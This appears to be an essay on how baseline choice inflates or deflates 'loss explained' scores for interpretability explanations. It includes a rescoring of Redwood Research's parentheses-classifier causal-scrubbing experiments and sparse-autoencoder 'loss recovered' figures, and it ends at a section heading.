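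The accuracy formula also fails when confidence varies between inputs. Suppose the network is always right, but gives its answer a probability of 0.999 on half the inputs and 0.9 on the other half. An explanation with 80% accuracy scores 81% against shuffled labels if all its mistakes fall on the less confident half, and 39% if they all fall on the more confident half. The score then depends mostly on how well the explanation does on the inputs where the network is most confident.

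### When some classes are much more common than others

With equally common classes, the uniform and class-frequency losses are the same. They separate as the data become imbalanced. If 99% of the examples belong to one class and 1% to the other, the uniform loss is still 0.693 nats, but the class-frequency loss is

−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.056 nats.

Always giving the common class a probability of 0.99 reduces the loss from the uniform baseline's 0.693 to 0.056. This "explains" (0.693 − 0.056) / 0.693 = 92% of a perfect network's improvement over that baseline. The percentage is higher for an imperfect network, because its improvement, the denominator, is smaller.

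The next table extends the example to a network that is always right with a confidence of 0.999. Each row replaces the network's output with something unrelated to the input, so all four should score low on a sensible measure.

| Replacement for the network's output | Loss (nats) | Against uniform | Against class frequencies | Against shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.693 | 0% | −1,158% | −406% |
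| The class frequencies | 0.056 | 92% | 0% | 60% |
| The common class, with probability 0.999 | 0.070 | 90% | −26% | 49% |
| The network's outputs, shuffled among the inputs | 0.138 | 80% | −149% | 0% |

The uniform loss is by far the most lenient baseline here, though it was the stricter one for the balanced classes in the last section. The shuffled-label loss is lower because most shuffled outputs name the common class and are still correct. But it is also too lenient, since always naming the common class scores 49%. In the accuracy formula, this constant answer is right 99% of the time and chance accuracy is 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02%, so the answer is about halfway from chance to perfect accuracy. On any two-class data, the score for always naming the common class approaches 50% as the rarer class gets rarer.

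An explanation can produce this constant answer without describing it. If the explanation leaves out the components that detect the rare class, and the evaluator replaces them with their average activations, the ablated network may predict the common class every time. The explanation would then score 90% against the uniform loss, even though it omits how the network detects the rare class, which is the only thing the network does that a constant answer could not.

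The uniform loss is a fair baseline when the evaluator has balanced the classes, or when the explanation is meant to cover the class frequencies the network has learned. An explanation of everything the network has learned since initialisation should get credit for those frequencies. The class-frequency loss is fair when the aim is to explain how the network uses its input, as it usually is for a circuit. Shuffled labels are suitable for measuring how much of the link between particular inputs and outputs survives the swaps, provided the outputs stay equally confident and the classes are reasonably balanced.

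When these conditions are in doubt, the class-frequency loss is the safest choice. It is never higher than the other two baselines, so as long as it is above the model loss, it never gives an explanation a higher score than they do. However, a useful explanation can score far below zero when the network is confident. In that case the evaluator can also report the shuffled-label score and the accuracy. For language models, researchers also use baselines such as the loss after zero ablation and the loss from predicting each token's overall frequency.

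### How statisticians and forecasters chose

Other fields have had to make the same choice, and they mostly settled on class frequencies. Economists met it when they modelled decisions such as whether a commuter drives or takes the bus. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, defines an index of the "proportion of variance explained" as

ρ² = 1 − L / L₀

where L is the log likelihood of the fitted model and L₀ is that of a model in which only "pure alternative effects" appear. Such a model has one constant for each option and no information about the traveller or the trip. At its best fit, it predicts each option's overall share. Since log likelihood is minus the cross-entropy multiplied by the number of observations, ρ² equals 1 − (model loss / class-frequency loss).

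Later users of the index have not always kept to this baseline. Mokhtarian (2016), in *Discrete choice models' ρ2*, notes that the benchmark is typically a model that treats all options as equally likely or one based on their market shares. *Mode and Destination Choice*, a course chapter from BYU TranspoLab, also presents both as baselines for ρ². The same ρ² can therefore mean different things in two studies. For example, if commuters have two options and 99% of them drive, a model that predicts only these shares has a ρ² of 0% against the market-share baseline and 92% against the equal-likelihood baseline.

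The same problem is extreme in online advertising, because people click on so few advertisements. If one in a hundred views leads to a click, always predicting 1% gives a loss of 0.056 nats, which is low only because clicks are rare. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) popularised normalized entropy as a measure for click-prediction systems. This is the average loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall click rate. A value of 1 means that the model does no better than always predicting that rate. One minus normalized entropy is ρ² with the class-frequency baseline.

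The *d2_log_loss_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, computes the "fraction of log loss explained". This score is zero for a model that always predicts the class proportions and negative for any model that does worse.

All these measures put 100% at a loss of zero, whereas the explained fraction puts it at the network's own loss. The conversion is a single division:

explained fraction against class frequencies = ρ² of the explanation / ρ² of the network

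If the ablated network has a ρ² of 0.45 and the intact network has 0.60, the explained fraction is 75%. An evaluator can get both values by running scikit-learn's function once on each set of output probabilities.

Weather forecasters use a formula even closer to the explained fraction. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines a skill score as

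(forecast's accuracy − reference accuracy) / (perfect accuracy − reference accuracy)

In weather forecasting, the reference is often climatology, a forecast based only on past conditions. The Climate Prediction Center often uses a 30-year average. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group on forecast evaluation, lists two other references that require no skill: random chance and persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay as it is.

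A simple baseline can be stronger than the one in common use. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that meteorologists had known for about 30 years that a weighted mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, but that this knowledge had little effect on how they measured skill. Similarly, if a trivial rule that looks at a network's input, such as "answer yes if the sentence contains a question mark", does well, the class-frequency loss is too easy for an explanation to beat, and the rule's loss is a better baseline.

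One of Wheatcroft's objections to skill scores is that a perfect forecast is usually unattainable, since nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. The explained fraction avoids this problem because the intact network attains its own loss by definition. Another objection is that a ratio of two averages is biased in small samples. In Wheatcroft's example, two forecasting systems are equally accurate on average, so the skill score should be zero, but its expected value over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2). That is −25% for 10 forecasts and −0.1% for 2,000. These figures apply only to that example, but an explained fraction computed on a few dozen prompts has the same weakness.

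### Whose class frequencies to use

The class frequencies can come from the network's training data or from the data used to test the explanation. The choice makes no difference if the two have the same mix of classes. In interpretability they often don't, because researchers write prompts to isolate one behaviour.

If the frequencies come from the training data, the constant guess's loss on the evaluation data is the entropy of the evaluation labels plus the KL divergence from the evaluation frequencies to the training frequencies. Evaluation frequencies therefore always give the lower baseline and the stricter score. The derivation is the same as for shuffled labels, with the training frequencies in place of the network's output.

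The baseline loss can depend heavily on which class frequencies it uses. Suppose the training data are split 99:1 and the evaluator builds a test set with equal numbers of each class. On this test set, guessing the training frequencies gives a mean loss of 2.31 nats, and guessing the test frequencies gives 0.69. A 50:50 guess therefore accounts for 70% of a perfect network's improvement over the first baseline, but none of its improvement over the second.

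Meteorologists have not fully settled which data the baseline should come from. Hamill and Juras (2006) write in *Measuring forecast skill* that climatological probabilities should ideally come from independent data, but that people commonly calculate them from the sample under evaluation. A baseline fitted to that sample also fits its random variation. For class frequencies, this usually lowers the baseline loss only slightly, by roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K classes and n examples when n is much larger than K. With two classes and 2,000 examples, that is 0.00025 nats.

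For explanations, the evaluation frequencies are the better default. The score measures the network's performance on the evaluation data, and an explanation should not score higher because of the mix of classes the evaluator chose. scikit-learn's function also takes its proportions from the evaluation labels. Training frequencies are useful for measuring how much the network gains from its input compared with relying on what was common in training. An evaluator who uses them should say so, because a reader cannot tell from the percentage.

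Even evaluation frequencies can be misleading if the data mix groups with different frequencies. Hamill and Juras illustrate this with an imaginary planet that has two small islands, where forecasting is impossible. Daily temperatures vary at random around a higher average on one island than on the other. The forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate, so they should show no skill at predicting whether the temperature will be above zero. But when Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 simulated days from each island and used the overall frequency of 50% as the reference, the forecasts appeared skilful, and the apparent skill grew as the islands' averages moved apart. If the averages are one standard deviation above and below zero, the skill is about 46%, all of which comes from knowing which island the forecast is for.

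A test set that combines two tasks can inflate an explained fraction in the same way. Suppose "yes" is correct on 90% of the questions in one task and 10% in the other, with equally many questions from each. The class-frequency loss is 0.69 nats for the pooled questions but 0.33 within each task. An explanation that only identifies the task and predicts that task's class frequencies therefore accounts for 53% of a perfect network's improvement over the pooled baseline. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each group separately, or computing the baseline within each group and taking a weighted average. Either method lowers the baseline here to 0.33 nats and the explanation's score to zero.

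## A worked case: the parentheses classifier

Chan and colleagues include Redwood Research's parentheses study in their account of causal scrubbing. The researchers published enough figures for anyone to rescore their explanations against a different baseline. The explanations score between 72% and 93% on the published scale, which uses the shuffled-label loss as its baseline, but between −113% and 48% against the class-frequency loss.

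### The network and its supposed algorithm

The network is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads in each layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The researchers tested their explanations on random strings. Because few random strings balance, the researchers raised the share of balanced ones to about 26%. They left out strings designed to fool other models, which are also hard for this network. The network's loss on the random strings is 0.0003 nats, compared with 4.30 nats when the labels are shuffled.

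A string balances if it passes two tests. The counting test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting test requires every opening parenthesis to have a closing partner later in the string. A single pass from right to left can check both by adding one to a running depth at each closing parenthesis and subtracting one at each opening parenthesis. The depth must never fall below zero and must end at zero.

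Redwood Research's hypothesis is that the network does nearly the same thing with proportions. Write p_i for the share of opening parentheses among those from position i to the end of the string. The counting test then becomes p_1 = 0.5, and the nesting test becomes p_i ≤ 0.5 at every position. The researchers number the attention heads by layer and by place within the layer, counting from zero, and they assign the work as follows:

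1. Head 0.0 computes p_i at every position.
2. The feed-forward layers after it turn these proportions into passes and failures.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the counting test to the position where the network forms its answer.
4. Head 2.1 checks whether the nesting test passed at every position, and brings that result to the same place.

The researchers already had a sign that this account was incomplete. If head 2.0 dealt only with counting, it should favour "balanced" on strings that fail only the nesting test, but it pushed the answer towards "unbalanced" on about half of them.

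### What each experiment claimed

Experiment 1a tests only the last two steps. For each reference string, causal scrubbing draws one string for each of the three heads and another at random for everything else that feeds directly into the answer. The strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 must have the same result as the reference string on the counting test, and the string for head 2.1 must have the same result on the nesting test. The reference string supplies only the label. The resulting loss is 0.52 nats, which gives a score of 88%.

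The only change in Experiment 1b is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 now check both that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. A balanced reference string can therefore no longer receive activations from a string like ")(()", which has equal counts but starts with a closing parenthesis. The loss falls to 0.30 and the score rises to 93%.

The next two experiments add claims about where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. In 2a they depend on head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis and on whether that parenthesis is an opening one. The loss is 0.55. Experiment 2b also specifies how head 0.0 encodes the proportion p:

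output of head 0.0 ≈ p × h_open + (1 − p) × h_close

Here h_open and h_close are the head's average contributions from an opening and a closing parenthesis. They point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the output moves along a line as p changes. In the test, the part of the output that the formula does not predict can come from any string. This hardly affects the loss, which supports the claim about the encoding. The result adds no evidence that the values of p are right, since wrong values would already have raised the loss in 2a.

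Experiment 3a sets these claims aside and returns to head 2.1. It draws a separate string for each position that the head reads, requiring agreement on the nesting test at that position only. This is a severe test because the head responds to a failure at any position, so one misleading position out of 40 can change a confident "balanced" to a confident "unbalanced". If each position had a 2% chance of being misleading, 40 independent draws would include at least one misleading position 55% of the time. The loss is 0.97. Experiment 3b reduces it to 0.68 by taking into account that head 0.0 also attends somewhat to earlier positions, which slightly changes the proportion it computes.

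Experiment 4 combines 2b with 3b. Its loss of 1.22 is close to the sum of theirs, and its score is 72%.

### The same losses against a constant guess

With 26% of the strings balanced, the class-frequency loss, which is that of the best constant guess, is

−0.26 × ln 0.26 − 0.74 × ln 0.74 = 0.573 nats.

The next table shows the experiments rescored against this loss. The last column is a recalculation, and the other figures come from the study's own table, where the number after ± is the standard error.

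| Experiment | Loss (nats) | Accuracy | Against shuffled labels | Against class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| 1b | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| 2a | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| 2b | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| 3a | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 85% | 77% | −69% |
| 3b | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| 4 | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

Changing the baseline from shuffled labels to a constant guess multiplies every unexplained fraction by 7.5. An explanation of this network therefore has to score about 87% against shuffled labels to match a constant guess. Only explanations 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b reach that score.

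Rescoring also multiplies the sampling error. With an uncertainty of 0.04 nats, the losses of experiments 1a, 2a and 2b are all within about 1.3 standard errors of the constant guess. That uncertainty is about 1 percentage point on the published scale but 7 points on the rescored one. A small inconsistency in the study is magnified in the same way. The table gives a loss of 0.53 for experiment 2b, but the discussion gives 0.56. The change from 0.53 to 0.56 would lower the published score from 88% to 87%, and the rescored one from 8% to 2%.

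Some differences that look minor against shuffled labels are much larger after rescoring. The researchers remarked that the result of 1a alone would not have shown that the hypothesis needed correcting. A score of 88% already looks like success, and the correction raises it only to 93%. After rescoring, the same correction raises the explanation's score from 9% to 48%.

Experiment 2a is a similar case. As a control, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output along the relevant paths with its output on a random string, which should lower the score sharply if the head matters there. The control still scored 84%, so the claim about head 0.0 accounts for only about 4 of the experiment's 88 points. With class frequencies as the baseline, the control scores about −20%.

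### Losses for each class

For some experiments, the researchers also reported the loss on balanced and unbalanced strings separately. Readers can check the table by averaging those losses with weights of 26% and 74%, respectively.

| | Loss on balanced strings | Loss on unbalanced strings | Total rebuilt from the classes | Total in the study's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (calculated) | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.573 | not given |
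| Experiment 1a | 1.31 | 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.52 |
| Experiment 1b | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.302 | 0.30 |
| Experiment 3a | 3.61 | about 0.04 (inferred) | not independent | 0.97 |

The rebuilt totals match the published ones to within rounding, and would give 1a and 1b scores of 8% and 47%. For 3a, the researchers gave only the loss on balanced strings, so the figure for unbalanced strings is the remainder of the total.

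Splitting the loss by class shows what went wrong in each case. In 1a, the scrubbed network does slightly better than the constant guess on both classes. In 1b, it halves the loss on balanced strings. In 3a, it is nearly perfect on unbalanced strings but very poor on balanced ones, which contribute about 97% of the loss. The average of 0.97 nats doesn't show this imbalance, which fits the researchers' account of a head that detects a failure somewhere among 40 unrelated positions and classifies the string as unbalanced.

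### How confidence affects both scales

When the labels are shuffled, the network is right 61% of the time, because most strings are unbalanced and it usually answers "unbalanced". Almost all of the 4.30-nat loss comes from the other 39% of answers. Each of these has a loss of about 11 nats, because the network typically gives the answer it rejects a probability of around 1 in 60,000.

The scrubbed networks' mistakes are less confident than the shuffled baseline's. In experiment 1a, 12% of the answers are wrong. Even if they caused the whole loss of 0.52 nats, the average loss per wrong answer would be only 4.3 nats. The same calculation for experiment 4 gives at most 6.8 nats. If the mistakes in 1a had been as confident as the baseline's, its loss would have been about 1.34 nats and its score 69%. Experiment 4 would have scored 53% instead of 72%. Nearly 20 points of each published score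 therefore come from the mistakes being less confident, even though the real network is almost always confident.

Against class frequencies, confident mistakes drag the scores down instead, so neither scale gives the amount of information that survives the swaps.

### The argument about the rock

The original write-up did not compare its results with a constant guess. The authors made that comparison later, in a comment under the post. They acknowledged that their final explanation does worse than a constant guess and that the comparison probably belonged in the results table.

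They still considered the explanation quite meaningful. They argued that getting down to such a loss is an achievement because the swaps preserve variance and the network is very confident. They also predicted that fitting a straight-line correction to the scrubbed network's log probabilities would make its outputs do much better than a constant guess. Anyone with the outputs could test this prediction.

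Tao Lin replied that there was nothing wrong with such evaluations in principle, but that the authors shouldn't expect anyone else to care about "worse-than-rock numbers" without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests. Redwood Research lists Lin as a co-author of the study.

Lin's objections had some effect. In the comments under Redwood Research's main post, the author who later called their confidence about "loss explained" a substantial mistake thanked Lin for harping on the point. The author also wrote that a result like 95% would have inclined them to think an explanation was basically correct. For this network, a score of 95% against shuffled labels corresponds to a loss of 0.215 nats, or 62% against class frequencies. That is well above what always predicting the class frequencies would achieve, but it may not be what most readers expect from a score of 95%.

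### Testing the defence

The published accuracies allow a rough test of the authors' prediction. In experiment 2b, the scrubbed network's loss is 0.53, barely below the constant guess's 0.573. But the network classifies 87% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for only 74%, so the network makes half as many mistakes. Its output therefore still carries information about individual strings, which might not be apparent from the loss alone.

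Suppose someone kept each of its answers but replaced the stated confidence with 0.87, which is how often the answers are right. The loss would be

−0.87 × ln 0.87 − 0.13 × ln 0.13 = 0.386 nats,

and the explained fraction against class frequencies would be (0.573 − 0.386) / 0.573, or 33%. The next table makes the same adjustment for other experiments, using each one's own accuracy. All the refitted figures are calculated from the published accuracies and do not come from new runs.

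| Experiment | Raw loss | Raw score | Loss at one honest confidence level | Score after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.52 | 9% | 0.367 | 36% |
| 1b | 0.30 | 48% | 0.303 | 47% |
| 2b | 0.53 | 8% | 0.386 | 33% |
| 3a | 0.97 | −69% | 0.423 | 26% |
| 3b | 0.68 | −19% | 0.367 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.22 | −113% | 0.471 | 18% |

The paper is right that its final explanation retains real information about the labels. But the explanation's refitted score is 18%, or between 15% and 20% if the accuracy is off by a point, which is far below 72%.

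Refitting does not improve the score in experiment 1b, because it assigns the same confidence to every answer, while the scrubbed network is evidently more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The best possible correction would keep that difference, so the refitted scores are estimates of the least that a good correction could achieve.

### Recalibrating before scoring

Correcting a classifier's confidence after training is called recalibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides cross-entropy into two parts. Calibration error is the loss that an ideal correction of the probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the loss that would remain, because the outputs don't fully distinguish the classes. The loss after recalibration therefore estimates the refinement error, and the drop in loss estimates the calibration error.

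With the class-frequency baseline, this gives the recalibrated score a definite meaning. The label entropy minus the refinement error is the information that the outputs carry about the label. If the evaluator recalibrates both the explanation and the network perfectly, then

explained fraction = information in the explanation's outputs / information in the network's outputs,

where "information" means information about the label, in nats. For the parentheses network, the denominator is practically the whole label entropy of 0.573.

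The most common method, temperature scaling, multiplies all the log probabilities by one number and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It doesn't change the model's answers, and it is unlikely to overfit because it fits only one number. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues note in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) that it leaves refinement unchanged, so any improvement in the loss comes from better calibration.

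Temperature scaling has a drawback for imbalanced data, however. In a two-class problem, turning the confidence all the way down gives 50:50 and a loss of 0.693, which is worse than the constant guess. The straight-line correction that the study's authors proposed avoids this by adding an offset:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

With a = 0 and b = ln(0.26 / 0.74) = −1.05, it reproduces the constant guess exactly. A proper fit therefore can't score below 0% on the data used to fit it, though it can on other data, which is one reason to keep the fitting and scoring data separate.

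For an explanation of a classifier, the whole calculation then goes like this:

1. Compute the constant guess's loss from the evaluation labels, and print it next to the explanation loss.
2. Split the explanation loss by class, and compare each part with the constant guess's loss on that class.
3. Divide the evaluation examples into two halves before making any swaps, so that no string supplies activations to both. Fit a and b on one half and measure the loss on the other.
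4. Recalibrate the intact network in the same way. If only the explanation gets this help, it may outscore a badly calibrated network.
5. Report the raw and recalibrated scores together, with the accuracy.

Both scores are necessary because recalibration can hide serious faults in an explanation. If the swaps left the parentheses network giving a probability of 0.51 to the right answer on every string, its raw loss would be 0.673 nats and its raw score −18%. Recalibration could turn each 0.51 into near certainty, which would bring the score to almost 100%. But the explanation would still be missing whatever makes the real network confident, and that may be most of the mechanism.

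An explanation that reverses every answer would also score nearly 100% if a could be negative, so the fit should keep a at zero or above. The offset can also hide a bias towards one class, like the one in experiment 3a, so the split by class should use the raw losses. Good calibration alone is not evidence for an explanation, because, as Plaud and colleagues point out, a forecast that always gives the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between individual cases.

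### Which frequencies the network learned

The rescoring uses the share of balanced strings in the evaluation data, 26%, but the network may have learned a different share. According to the study's appendix, the researchers trained it on a class-balanced dataset. Guessing at the training frequencies would mean giving each class a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693 nats on the evaluation strings.

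| Experiment | Against evaluation frequencies (0.573) | Against 50:50 (0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 9% | 25% |
| 1b | 48% | 57% |
| 2b | 8% | 24% |
| 4 | −113% | −76% |

The final explanation does worse than a constant guess under either baseline. The choice of baseline matters more for 1a and 2b, because it determines whether they count as a modest success or as no better than a constant guess.

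The appendix seems inconsistent on this point. It also describes about 92% of the training data as random strings, among which the researchers had raised the share of balanced strings to about 26%. Even if all the remaining strings were balanced, balanced strings would make up only about a third of the total. The researchers may have weighted the classes equally during training, or "class-balanced" may be a mistake. If the true share were one third, the guess would have a loss of 0.586 nats, and the scores would be almost the same as those in the first column.

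Training on equal classes could also have affected the scrubbed network. When the swaps leave it with little evidence, such a network should predict roughly 50:50, which gives "balanced" too much probability for these data. But the per-class losses show that it leans strongly towards "unbalanced". The mismatch in class frequencies is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the poor scores, and the swaps themselves are a more likely cause.

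### When a more detailed explanation scores better

Extra claims permit more swaps, so they should normally raise the loss or leave it unchanged. In two variants of experiment 3a they lowered it, and the researchers did not believe this result.

At each position, head 2.1 reads a sum of several terms. Experiment 3a takes the whole sum from one string that agrees with the reference on the nesting test at that position. Experiment 3d tests the claim that only three of the terms matter, those from the first attention layer and the first two feed-forward layers. It takes those three from one such string and the remaining terms from a random one. Experiment 3c is the same except that it takes each of the three from a different such string.

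| Experiment | How the test draws the terms at each position | Loss (nats) | Against shuffled labels | Against class frequencies | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | All from one string | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | −69% | 26% |
| 3d | Three important terms from one string, the rest from another | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% | −41% | 33% |
| 3c | Each important term from its own string, the rest from another | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% | −20% | 33% |

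The researchers traced the improvement to the stray signals that made 3a so hard. Some strings pass the nesting test at a position but still carry a weak "unbalanced" signal there. When all the terms come from one such string, head 2.1 receives the full signal and responds to it. Mixing terms from several strings dilutes the signal, so the head is less likely to produce a false positive. The scrubbed network does better because scrubbing weakens a signal that the explanation omits.

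They concluded that the gains were not legitimate. If it is harmless to draw the terms separately, as 3c and 3d claim, it must also be harmless to draw them together. They again propose an adversary, who this time may insist on any swap that the explanation permits. The adversary would ask for the terms to come from one string, which turns both experiments back into 3a, with its loss of 0.97. Neither of the earlier corrections would have caught this, because the more detailed explanations still score better than 3a both against class frequencies and after refitting.

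Geng and colleagues describe a similar problem with circuits. A circuit may score well because its computation happens to suit the replacement activations, even if it does not recover the mechanism the network normally uses. Averaging over random replacements does not remove this advantage, because the advantage raises the average score itself.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds an adversary into the search for an explanation. The method breaks a network's weight matrices into components and estimates which of them matter on each input. If a component does not matter, it can be switched off, left on or set anywhere in between, in any combination with the others, without adding much error. Testing every combination would take far too many runs, so the researchers sample some at random and look for the most damaging ones with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the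 settings in whichever direction increases the error.

Wherever a finished explanation allows several activations to come from different inputs, an evaluator can simply run the test twice, once with a separately drawn input for each activation and once with a single input drawn for all of them, and report the higher loss. For experiment 3c, this would have lowered the published score from 84% to 77%.

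## Scoring explanations of language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so it has tens of thousands of possible answers rather than the parentheses classifier's two. The label is the token that actually follows, so any text already contains its labels, and a passage of 128 tokens provides 127 examples. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over positions.

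Text rarely has a single right continuation. After "She put the book on the", the next word could reasonably be "table", "shelf" or "floor". Even an ideal predictor would therefore have a loss well above zero, and nobody knows its exact value.

### How autoencoders get a "loss recovered" score

Many of the published scores for language models evaluate sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's activations in terms of features, which they hope correspond to recognisable concepts. It may have tens of thousands or even millions of features, but only a few should be active on any one token. It then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

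reconstruction = constant + sum of (strength × direction) over the active features

Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space, and the constant is the same for every token. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features.

As an explanation, an autoencoder amounts to the claim that whatever its reconstruction leaves out doesn't matter. A researcher tests this by running the language model three times on the same text:

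1. Leave the model alone and record its average loss, H_orig.
2. At one chosen site, replace each activation with its reconstruction, let the later layers continue from there, and record the loss, H*.
3. Set the activations at that site to zero and record the loss, H₀.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that compares more than 200 autoencoders, define loss recovered as

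(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

This is the explained fraction with zero ablation as the baseline and the signs reversed in both numerator and denominator. The measure is older than the benchmark. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used an equivalent formula and credited the measure to 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic.

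As with the label-only explanation, a perfect score is possible without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that describes the same activations along different axes. It reconstructs them perfectly, but uses about as many components per token as the activation has dimensions. In an earlier OpenAI study, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature at a time, but reveal no structure. Researchers therefore usually plot loss recovered against the average number of active features, and Karvonen and colleagues regard a good curve as necessary but not sufficient.

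### One autoencoder, four baselines

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 with an autoencoder in place and to 13 under zero ablation. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%.

Using the uniform loss as the baseline instead of zero ablation barely changes the score. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token equal probability results in a loss of ln 50,257 = 10.82 nats, and the score becomes 7.82 / 8.82 = 89%. With a vocabulary this large, the uniform loss is almost as high as the loss under zero ablation.

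The class-frequency loss, which here comes from predicting every token's overall frequency, should be stricter. A bigram predictor is stricter still, because it also uses the token immediately before. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give the entropy of both on the Pile, a large text collection, as 2.89 bits per byte for token frequencies and 2.04 for bigrams. The conversion formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026) can be rearranged to give

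nats per token = bits per byte × ln 2 × bytes per token

Assuming a token averages four bytes, the losses are 2.89 × 0.693 × 4 = 8.0 nats per token and 2.04 × 0.693 × 4 = 5.7 nats per token.

| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 13 | 91% | 9% |
| Uniform guess | 10.8 | 89% | 11% |
| Token frequencies | about 8.0 | 83% | 17% |
| Bigrams | about 5.7 | 73% | 27% |

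With three bytes per token, the last two scores would be 75% and 55%. Anyone with the evaluation text can count its bytes and tokens instead of assuming a ratio.

Training records offer a rough check on these estimates. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on artificial text generated from token frequencies or bigrams alone. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between about 64 and 256 training steps, and they matched token frequencies before bigrams. According to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the loss of one small Pythia model on ordinary text was 11.04 nats after 2 steps, 8.19 after 128 and 5.43 after 1,000. The evaluation texts differ, but a loss of about 8 nats is plausible for a network that has learned little beyond token frequencies.

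The token-frequency baseline therefore helps only a little. It nearly doubles the unexplained fraction, whereas switching to class frequencies multiplied the parentheses classifier's by 7.5. In this example, a predictor that uses only token frequencies is 6 nats worse than the model, and that gap covers everything the model gets from context. Using just the previous token, the easiest part of that context to exploit, lowers the loss by about 2.4 nats, so a bigram predictor would score 39% against the token-frequency baseline. An explanation meant to cover grammar, facts or reasoning shouldn't get credit for those 2.4 nats, so the bigram loss is the fairer baseline.

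Bigram frequencies are harder to estimate than token frequencies. The benchmark's test of loss recovered uses 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, fitting token frequencies to that sample would lower the baseline loss by very roughly 0.06 nats. But there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so the evaluator has to count pairs in a much larger separate corpus and assign some probability to pairs that never occur there. Otherwise, a single unseen pair in the test sample would make the loss infinite.

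These baselines also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) found that training tokenizers on more text raised the entropy of individual tokens but lowered the entropy of a token given the ones before it. A token-frequency loss computed with one model's tokenizer therefore can't serve as the baseline for a model that uses a different one.

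### Why scores from different sites don't compare

The 13 nats in the example are realistic, but zero ablation can produce very different losses within one network. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the underlying losses for autoencoders at several sites in Gemma-7B, a Google language model whose own loss was 2.54 nats on their data. The table shows some of their standard autoencoders. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, so replacing it affects everything the network has computed so far. The last column gives each score recalculated against a uniform guess over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, which has a loss of 12.45 nats.

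| Site | Loss under zero ablation | Loss with autoencoder | Increase over the model | Loss recovered | Against uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 16.15 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 95% | 94% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 3.44 | 0.90 | 97% | 91% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 12.45 | 6.32 | 3.78 | 62% | 62% |
| Feed-forward, layer 13 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 0.03 | 33% | 99.7% |
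| Feed-forward, layer 27 | 26.11 | 5.78 | 3.23 | 86% | 67% |

The autoencoder that adds the least loss has the lowest score. At the feed-forward site in layer 13, the autoencoder adds 0.03 nats to the loss, but zero ablation, which replaces the site's output with zeros, adds only 0.05, so the score is 33%. In the residual stream at the same layer, an autoencoder that adds thirty times as much loss scores 97%, because zero ablation there adds nearly 28 nats.

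Layer 27 is Gemma's last, and after it the network only converts the residual stream into probabilities. A residual stream of zeros gives every token the same probability, which is why zero ablation there matches the uniform loss exactly. The losses of 16 to 30 nats at earlier layers are worse than a uniform guess, so the damaged network must be confidently predicting wrong tokens. Zero ablation can therefore be an even more lenient baseline than a uniform guess, for the same reason that shuffled labels were so lenient for the parentheses classifier.

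Measuring every site against the uniform loss restores the order of the raw increases in loss, but on that scale even deleting the feed-forward output in layer 13 would score 99.5%. Both columns are needed because only the uniform column shows how well the whole network still works, and only the zero-ablation column shows how much of one site's contribution the autoencoder preserves.

### The dispute over zero ablation

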